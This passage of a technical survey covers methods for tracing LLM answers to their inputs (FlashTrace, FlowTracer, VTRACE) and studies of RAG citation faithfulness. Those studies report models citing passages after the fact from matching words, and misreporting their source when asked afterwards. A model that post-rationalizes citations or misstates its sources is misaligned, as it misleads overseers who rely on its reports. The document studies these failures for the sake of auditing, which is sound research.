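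Their method, FlashTrace, sends the credit on the reasoning back to the input. It first attributes the answer to all earlier text, using the closeness measure from ALTI. It then attributes the reasoning, giving each reasoning token the weight it received in the first pass. If ρ is the share of credit that fell on the reasoning, an input token's final score after one extra pass is

score = first-pass score + ρ × second-pass score.

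Suppose the first pass over a loan decision assigns 0.06 to the applicant's income, 0.04 to the postcode and 0.90 to the reasoning. The second pass attributes the reasoning to its inputs, assigning 0.10 to the income, 0.30 to the postcode and 0.60 to earlier reasoning. The income's final score is 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.15, and the postcode's is 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.31. The first pass alone would have ranked the income above the postcode.

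FlashTrace is fast because it treats a span of text as one target. The content a source token can deliver through a head is the same for every reading position, so the method adds up the attention weights first and multiplies by that content once. Attributing 5,000 generated tokens took less than 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for Information Flow Routes applied token by token. But treating the span as one target loses detail. Pan and colleagues warn that FlashTrace can miss evidence spread thinly over many tokens and can give too much credit to formatting. In such cases, they advise treating its scores as a rough guide to location.

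On the variable-tracking tasks, FlashTrace ranked 51–76% of the relevant input tokens in its top tenth, compared with 14–25% for Information Flow Routes. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a newer method with FlashTrace on a simpler task, finding facts planted in long texts. They report recall 6 to 24 percentage points higher than FlashTrace's on the attention model they tested. DeltaTrace's scores can also be positive or negative, which distinguishes text that supports a response from text that counts against it.

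### Finding the tokens that pass information on

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, set out to find the important tokens within the reasoning, so that training could concentrate on them. Their method, FlowTracer, draws a connection from every token to each later one, with a strength W equal to the average attention between them. It then calculates how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

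h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k), where the sum runs over later tokens and the end point after the answer has h = 1.

The share of token i's flow that goes to token k is Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i). These shares add up to 1, and none of the flow goes to a dead end, where h = 0. Suppose an idea has a connection of 0.6 to a line of reasoning the model later abandoned (h = 0) and a connection of 0.3 to a line that led to the answer (h = 0.5). Then h for the idea is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and all of its flow follows the weaker connection.

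FlowTracer next sends an equal amount of flow from every question token and measures how much passes through each token on its way to the answer. This finds relays, but because every question token sends the same amount, the method isn't designed to show which part of the question mattered most. In Qwen3-4B's solutions to school mathematics problems, the high-flow tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names. These resemble the punctuation relays that Tigges and colleagues found, although averaged attention also gives high weights to tokens that heads attend to by default.

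### One route or all of them

FlowTracer and Tokengeist can follow several branches, and *Tracing the Evidence* goes further by counting every path. Its method, VTRACE, explains responses by models that read images and text. For each pair of tokens, it estimates how much the earlier one contributed to the later one, averaged over layers. If W is the table of these direct contributions, scaled so that the largest is 1, the sum over all paths is

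R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I.

W² covers two-step paths, W³ covers three-step paths, and γ sets the weight of long paths relative to short ones. Every step leads to a later token, so the series is finite and the formula on the right gives its exact sum.

In the earlier example, an image patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution alone, 51st by its strongest path, and 2nd by the sum over all paths. Its information had passed through several words of the response, including "wearing" and "badge".

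An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose γ = 0.5, and the cap has a direct connection of 0.02 to the answer. The cap also reaches the answer through five written words, with connections of 0.3 and 0.4 on each route. A background patch has a direct connection of 0.10 and one relayed route, with connections of 0.4 and 0.5.

| Patch | Direct path | Strongest path | All paths |
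|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Background | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The cap ranks first only when the routes are summed, because none of its routes is strong on its own. A source that the model mentions repeatedly in its reasoning could easily have this pattern.

Jin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with RIFT, which scores a token by its single best route. They hypothesize that the information determining an answer travels along a few strong routes, and that the many weak routes together produce the bias towards early tokens described earlier.

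The two results come from very different experiments:

| | RIFT | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the graph | Each token after each layer | Each token once, with layers averaged |
| Connections | Attention weights and residual connections | Estimated content delivered, positive part only |
| Task | Copy a letter or word from a short prompt | Answer questions about images with written reasoning |
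| Test | Replace one token and measure the change in the answer's score | Remove or restore many tokens and measure the probability of the whole original response |

Copying one word may depend on one strong route, while reasoning about an image can mention the same evidence many times, so both findings could be correct for their own tasks.

VTRACE's graph still has some of the position bias that Jin and colleagues describe. If every connection has the same strength c, a token k places before the answer has C(k − 1, m − 1) paths with m steps, and summing over all paths gives it a score of γc(1 + γc)ᵏ⁻¹. With γc = 0.001, a token 1,000 places back scores 2.7 times as much as the answer's immediate neighbour. With γc = 0.01, it scores about 20,000 times as much. The bias therefore grows with the strength of the typical connection. Comparing VTRACE with a ranking by position alone would show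 how much the bias contributes to its results.

VTRACE's final score also includes paths that start at an earlier token and only pass through the one being scored, so a comma in the prompt can still get credit for information it relays. To rank image patches and text tokens together, VTRACE scales the patches' scores by how much the response depends on the image as a whole. It measures this dependence by masking all of the image, all of the text, or both.

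Counting indirect paths improved VTRACE's results in its own tests. When the researchers restored input tokens in order of their scores, the average probability measure was 0.61 for the full method and 0.47 without indirect paths. Tokengeist reports only a small gain at the level of whole turns. Following two turns per step instead of one raised edge F1 from 0.729 to 0.736 on a set of ConFETTI phrases kept for tuning.

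### Fixed reasoning and regenerated reasoning

All these removal results depend on what the experimenter does with the model's written text after changing a source. The experimenter can keep the text as it was, which takes less compute, or have the model write it again.

In the earlier bank statement example, the model writes "the balance is 4,200 euros" before deciding on a loan. Suppose it approves the loan with probability 0.95, and an experimenter then changes the balance in the statement to 200. Assume the model always copies the balance correctly into this sentence.

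| Test | Probability before | Probability after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the statement, keep the sentence, score "approve" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Keep the statement, change the sentence, score "approve" | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Change the statement, regenerate the sentence, score "approve" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Change the statement, score the whole original text | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

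In the first row, removing the statement leaves the relay in place. The model still reads "4,200" in its own sentence and mostly acts on it, so the test makes the statement look unimportant. The third row regenerates the text, so it measures the statement's total effect on the decision. That effect is nine times as large as the one in the first row because most of it goes through the model's choice of words.

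The last row corresponds to what FlashTrace's and VTRACE's tests measure. Both score the probability of the complete original response, including its reasoning. This probability falls when a source influenced what the model wrote, even if the answer isn't affected. If a change in the statement's letterhead led the model to write "the account holds 4,200 euros", the original text would become just as improbable, even though the loan decision stayed the same. VTRACE's test also averages over all the response's tokens, so in a 500-token response, a one-word decision has a weight of only 1/500 in the average log-probability.

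This makes it hard to judge what FlashTrace's recursion contributes. On questions that required several steps, its score for deleting the highest-ranked tokens (lower is better) was 0.127 without recursion and 0.128, 0.130 and 0.133 with one, two and three extra passes. Pan and colleagues describe the first extra pass as a significant improvement, but these scores hardly differ, and a second measure improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. The versions may rank the input tokens similarly. The test can't show whether recursion finds more of what drove the answer, because the reasoning is held fixed.

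VTRACE's test also keeps the written words fixed, so its gain from indirect paths can't reflect changes in them. The gain could come from information relayed through the internal states of prompt and response tokens, or from a ranking that is better for some other reason, such as position.

Dong and colleagues chose 20% of the tokens, prevented the model from using them when processing later tokens, and had it write its solution again.

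| Tokens blocked | Final answer changed | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

High-flow tokens clearly mattered more than others for the final answer, but the reason is less certain. Many were punctuation marks, and blocking a token that attention heads use as a default target could disrupt the model without removing any information about the problem. When a model picks its words at random, regenerating the text can also change the answer without any intervention, so the test needs several runs on the unchanged input for comparison.

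Regenerating responses also takes much more computation. Pan and colleagues could evaluate a fixed response of any length with 20 passes through the model. Regenerating ten responses for each of 40 documents requires 400 complete responses, plus those for the unchanged input. In an agent's conversation, changing a source can also alter tool calls and the user's replies, so the experimenter needs software that can supply new results. Even when nobody had changed a source, the models in Tang and colleagues' replays reproduced only about half of the original tool calls.

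Testing one link at a time takes less computation. In the airline example, an experimenter could change the eligibility judgment in turn 24 and regenerate turn 28, then change the illness in turn 23 and regenerate turn 24. These two short experiments would test two links of the trace but would not fully establish the chain, because the illness might affect only the wording of turn 24 while the refund claim depended on something else in that turn. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to change the illness and regenerate everything from turn 24 to turn 28.

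## Do citations show which document an answer came from?

A citation such as [2] is text the model writes, like the rest of its answer. It often points to a passage that supports the answer. But experiments show that the model can choose which passage to cite based on matching words and names, even when the answer came from somewhere else.

### Supporting an answer and producing it

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to a question, and software numbers them and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers and cites passages by number. A citation is correct if the passage supports the sentence that cites it, and the usual audit, a citation check, tests only this.

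*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) explains why a correct citation can still be unfaithful. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that it is Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model answers from memory and then cites document 1 because it matches the answer, the output is the same, but the citation is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Citing document 2 just because it mentions Berlin is also post-rationalization, but that citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful.

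The difference matters when a document changes. Suppose a bank's assistant states that the limit for unsecured loans is 5,000 euros and correctly cites the lending policy. If the bank then lowers the limit in that document to 3,000, an assistant that read the figure there will give the new limit, but one that remembered it may not.

Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a citation is faithful if the document was in the context, supports the statement, and causally affected the statement. This is stricter than asking whether the model used the document. If a model misreads the policy and states the wrong limit, a citation to the policy would help an overseer find the source of the error, but it would not count as faithful because the policy doesn't support the statement.

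Some audits treat a passage that supports a sentence as the sentence's source. *CiteEval* (2025) credits a sentence to retrieval if the retrieved passages support it even partly, and to the model's own knowledge only if the information can't be found in or inferred from the question, the passages or the rest of the response. A fact the model recalled from memory therefore counts as retrieved if it also appears in a passage.

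### Planting the answer's words in another passage

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model could be led to cite irrelevant text. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then appended a cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and had the model answer again.

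When the altered document was random, 12% of the answers that repeated the phrase cited that document as the source of the phrase. The share was 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The experiment had no control to show how often a citation would have moved without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one. Their test works as follows:

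1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers from five passages, with one citation per sentence.
2. The researchers pick the four consecutive words of a sentence with the most characters and append them to a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.
4. They subtract the rate at which this happens without the planted words.

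In the main test, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it gives the original answer with the original citation. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57% for Command R+, because the models and planted phrases differ, and Khan and Bhuyan also counted answers that didn't repeat the phrase.

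The control mattered more when the altered passage was one the answer already cited for another sentence. After planting, 79–90% of the answers cited that passage for at least one sentence, but all of them did without planting, because the researchers had selected passages that the answers cited.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows the share of citations that moved.

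| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent clearly improved. The only statistically significant change was R-Search's increase on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant under two other ways of running or scoring the test. This is expected when the reward ignores citations, since citing the wrong passage doesn't lower it. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had learned to.

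### Does a moved citation prove that the original was unfaithful?

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

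This shows that matching words can determine which passage a model cites. It doesn't show where the first answer came from, because the second run had a different input. In the second run, the cartoon passage contained part of the answer, so the model may have read it there. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing that passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, and they didn't check the moved citations by hand. Wallat and colleagues also note that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer.

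A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence that the answer came from the cited passage. A model could remember that Ledger played the Joker, compare the passages by meaning, and cite the right one every time. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions from memory, and planting moves the citations for 10 of these and for 4 of the other 40. The test result is 14%, although 60% of the original citations were unfaithful. The result would also be 14% if the model had answered every question from the cited passage and 14 citations had moved.

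A more direct test is to put a false answer in the passage that the model originally cited, much as Sun and colleagues did. But if the passage about Ledger named another actor and the model still answered "Heath Ledger", it might have relied on memory both times, or it might have used the original passage and turned to memory only because the edited one was implausible. Wallat and colleagues list sensitivity to such changes as a condition for faithfulness, but their experiment tests only the effect of irrelevant text.

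### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes it add a citation. Each prompt contained one document, a question, and an instruction to cite the document only if it was relevant. Two runs used the same question about Uganda's capital. In one, the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and in the other, it gave an unrelated fact in the same form.

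The researchers patched states between the two runs and measured the difference between the logits of an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They found roughly three stages:

1. At "Uganda" in the document, the first feed-forward layer adds information about the name.
2. "Uganda" in the question picks up this information, which marks it as a name that also appears in the document.
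3. Many attention heads and feed-forward layers, especially in layers 10 to 20, respond to the mark. Later layers at the end of the answer then favour the bracket over the full stop.

The second "Uganda" is therefore a relay. Patching its state was enough to restore or remove the citation. The question's text was the same in both runs, so someone reading the prompt could not see the difference.

The state at the answer token, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation, although signals from earlier positions came together there in the later layers. That state might be expected to be decisive if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites a document may depend on matching names, in a process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

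Their other interventions support this. Multiplying the outputs of components that promoted citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Multiplying the outputs of components that citing depended on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. These interventions can therefore change whether the model cites with little effect on its answers. But the researchers didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so citing and answering could still share components.

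The comparison also changed two things at once, because the unrelated document neither mentioned Uganda nor supported the answer. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether the name alone is enough.

Strengthening the same components did little for questions that need several documents. On 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, the share of answers that cited all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some answers failed only because of their format, such as "from Document 1" instead of a number in brackets. The mark may also be of limited use here, because knowing that a name appeared in some document isn't enough to tell which documents the answer needs.

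### Asking the model for its source

An overseer can also ask the model afterwards where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then had to say whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

In one experiment, models read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". Before asking the models for their source, the researchers deleted the vectors stored for the document or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document. The models still named the document as their source in every case, even though they could quote the replacement when asked.

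The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer, "Paris". In one run the document supported the answer, and in the other it was irrelevant. When they copied the vectors stored for the question and answer from one run into the other, the model's report changed to match the copied vectors in 100% of cases, although the document stayed the same. These rates cover only runs in which the model originally gave the expected answer and report, which was over 90% of runs in nearly every condition.

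The question and answer tokens therefore relay information about the source. An overseer who deletes the document after the model has answered and then asks again will learn nothing about whether the model used it, because those tokens still carry information from the document.

A model's report may be related to how it answered. Afendulev and colleagues found that shifting the value vectors along a particular direction changed the report. When they shifted the vectors along this direction while the model was answering, the answer switched between the document's and the remembered one in 51–85% of cases, despite the model's instructions. But they had found the direction by comparing supporting documents with irrelevant ones, so it may represent whether a supporting document was available rather than whether the model used it. The models had also learned "Paris" in training, yet they normally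 named the document when it supported that answer.

### How documents mix inside the model

Tracing an answer to a position inside a document doesn't always identify the document the information came from. In an ordinary transformer, the internal state at each token can contain information from any earlier document in the prompt. Suppose document 1 says that Northgate Ltd lost its licence, and document 2 begins, "Northgate Ltd employs 40 people." The state at "Northgate" in document 2 can contain the fact that the company lost its licence. If the model uses that state when deciding on a loan, an attribution that divides credit by position will credit document 2 for information from document 1.

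Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, give a formula for this mixing in the first layer. Compared with processing a document alone, reading the earlier documents changes a head's output at one of its tokens by

α × (output from earlier documents − output from its own document and the instructions),

plus a correction for the token's changed position. Here α is the share of attention that the token gives to earlier documents. If α is 0.2, the earlier documents would deliver 1 and the token's own text 0, the change is 0.2. In question answering and software documentation, the average α rose with a document's place in the prompt. *DARIC* (2026) also found that the gap between states computed in isolation and in context grows with each successive document.

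A changed state may not contain a usable copy of an earlier fact. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) examined how models copy names from a text. The words around a name helped the model copy it later, but when the researchers blocked the output position from reading the name itself, almost all the answers were wrong. These words therefore seemed mainly to direct the model's attention, as "star" did in the image task. Some indefinite descriptions (phrases like "a doctor") did store information about the name, though. Mixing can pass on either a fact or a signal about where to find it, and the size of α doesn't show which.

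### The cost of keeping documents separate

A model can avoid this mixing by processing each document in isolation, so that a document's vectors contain nothing from the other documents. But tokens in the question and the answer can still gather information from all of them, so isolation doesn't prevent relaying through words like the second "Uganda". Developers who isolate documents usually do it to save computation, since they can store a document's vectors and reuse them in other prompts.

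Without special training, isolation makes models much less accurate. *CacheBlend* (2024) showed early on that it can lead to wrong answers. Peng and colleagues tested three models on four datasets, using questions whose answer was in a single document. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly with ordinary processing and wrongly without the documents. With isolation, the models got 19–100% of these wrong, depending on the model and dataset.

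Similar documents made the problem worse in general question answering, where 40–63% of the answers after isolation included a name or number that appeared in another passage but not in the correct one. Isolation therefore makes it clear which document a state came from, but it can make the model more likely to take its answer from the wrong document.

Training can recover much of the accuracy. *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024) reported that a model trained for isolation kept its original accuracy. But Peng and colleagues found that a model from this line of work still lost 60% of the questions they counted on one dataset. Li, Zhang and colleagues had better results in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026), where they trained models with isolated text blocks to imitate the original models. The table shows scores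 out of 100 for answering questions from several documents.

| Model | Ordinary processing | Isolation without training | Isolation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9 | 28.4 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | 28.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.3 | 32.5 | 46.3 |

On this benchmark, isolation barely lowers scores after suitable training. Peng and colleagues' losses aren't comparable with these scores, though, because the scores also count questions that the original models got wrong. A trained model could therefore lose some correct answers and gain others without changing its average.

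Another remedy is to recompute only the passage with the answer, letting it read the isolated passages before it. Peng and colleagues found that this recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the passage an overseer would most want to trace could then contain information from the others. When they inserted the recomputed states into the isolated context, these also worked better than states from ordinary processing. This suggests that the passage's states need to fit those of the other passages, and that the problem isn't only missing information from earlier documents.

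Software can also separate documents before the final prompt. *AttriSwarm* (2026) describes a system that examines pages separately, filters the evidence, and then combines it. As the researchers added irrelevant pages, the share of the system's citations that pointed to them grew more slowly than with the comparison methods.

### Audits that use the model's internals

Auditors can also look for the passages that influenced an answer. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe a two-step method for doing this, called MIRAGE, in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

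First, it compares the model's next-token probabilities at each point in the answer with the documents (P) and without them (Q):

difference = Σ P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)].

Suppose the model is choosing between "2019" and "2020". If the documents raise the probability of "2019" from 0.1 to 0.9, the difference is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9) = 1.76. If the probability of "2019" is 0.9 with or without the documents, the difference is 0. In its simplest form, MIRAGE selects tokens whose difference is more than one standard deviation above the answer's average.

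Second, for each selected token, MIRAGE finds the token the model would have been most likely to produce without the documents. It then uses gradients to find which words in the documents most affect the choice between these two tokens, and cites the documents that contain those words. The gradients account for influence that passes through relay tokens in the prompt. But both steps keep the earlier words of the answer fixed, so MIRAGE can miss a document that affected a later word only through those earlier words.

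Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements in five languages. Agreement was 83.4%, or 86.7% when they used some of the human judgements to set the threshold. A model that checks whether a document supports an answer agreed with people in 68.0% of cases, or 84.2% after machine translation into English. On longer English answers from Zephyr, MIRAGE's citations scored an F1 of 45.6 out of 100, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own citations. For Llama 2, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0.

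In one comparison, people had judged whether a document supported an answer. In the other, a support-checking model scored the longer answers. Both comparisons measure correctness, so they don't show that MIRAGE is more faithful. A faithful audit should sometimes disagree with such judgements, for example when a model answers from memory with a fact that a document also states.

Qi and colleagues argue for their method, MIRAGE, with an example where it disagreed with the support check. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, while the cited document explained that the code stops an alarm after it has gone off. The support check accepted the citation even though the document doesn't support the claim, while MIRAGE cited no document. But Zephyr may have got the idea from that document and misunderstood it, in which case MIRAGE missed the source. Removing the document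 and generating the answer again would help settle this.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) compares how well different audits distinguish claims that depended on the context from claims that did not. Support checks could not tell them apart. The best method compared the probability of the token carrying the disputed value with and without the context, much like MIRAGE's first step. Comparing whole sentences worked less well, and attributing claims to passages worked worse still. Measurements made only with the context present did no better than chance on five of six models. An audit therefore needs the comparison without the context, but this comparison shows only that the context mattered, not which document in it did.

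Identifying the document an answer came from is still difficult. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) confirms Sun and colleagues' finding that MechLight does this best, while integrated gradients and attention often fail to show which of two documents a model used.

Attributions based on a model's internals can also be unfaithful. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* reports that when the model answers from memory, the attention head used for attribution still attends to the answer's place in the passage, even after the researchers replaced the answer there with a punctuation mark. An audit based on this head alone could therefore cite a passage that did not supply the answer. The method's attributions for Llama-3-8B also became less accurate as questions required more steps, with F1 falling from 0.59 for one step to 0.43 for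 five.

Checking only the cited passages also misses documents that influenced the answer but weren't cited. *ProvenAI* (2026) calls this the citation-influence gap and describes a case where every citation passed the audit, yet some of the influence came from uncited documents. Its influence scores are only approximate because they compare the text of answers rather than the model's probabilities. To find uncited documents that influenced the answer, an audit has to test every document in the prompt, for example with ContextCite's random removals.
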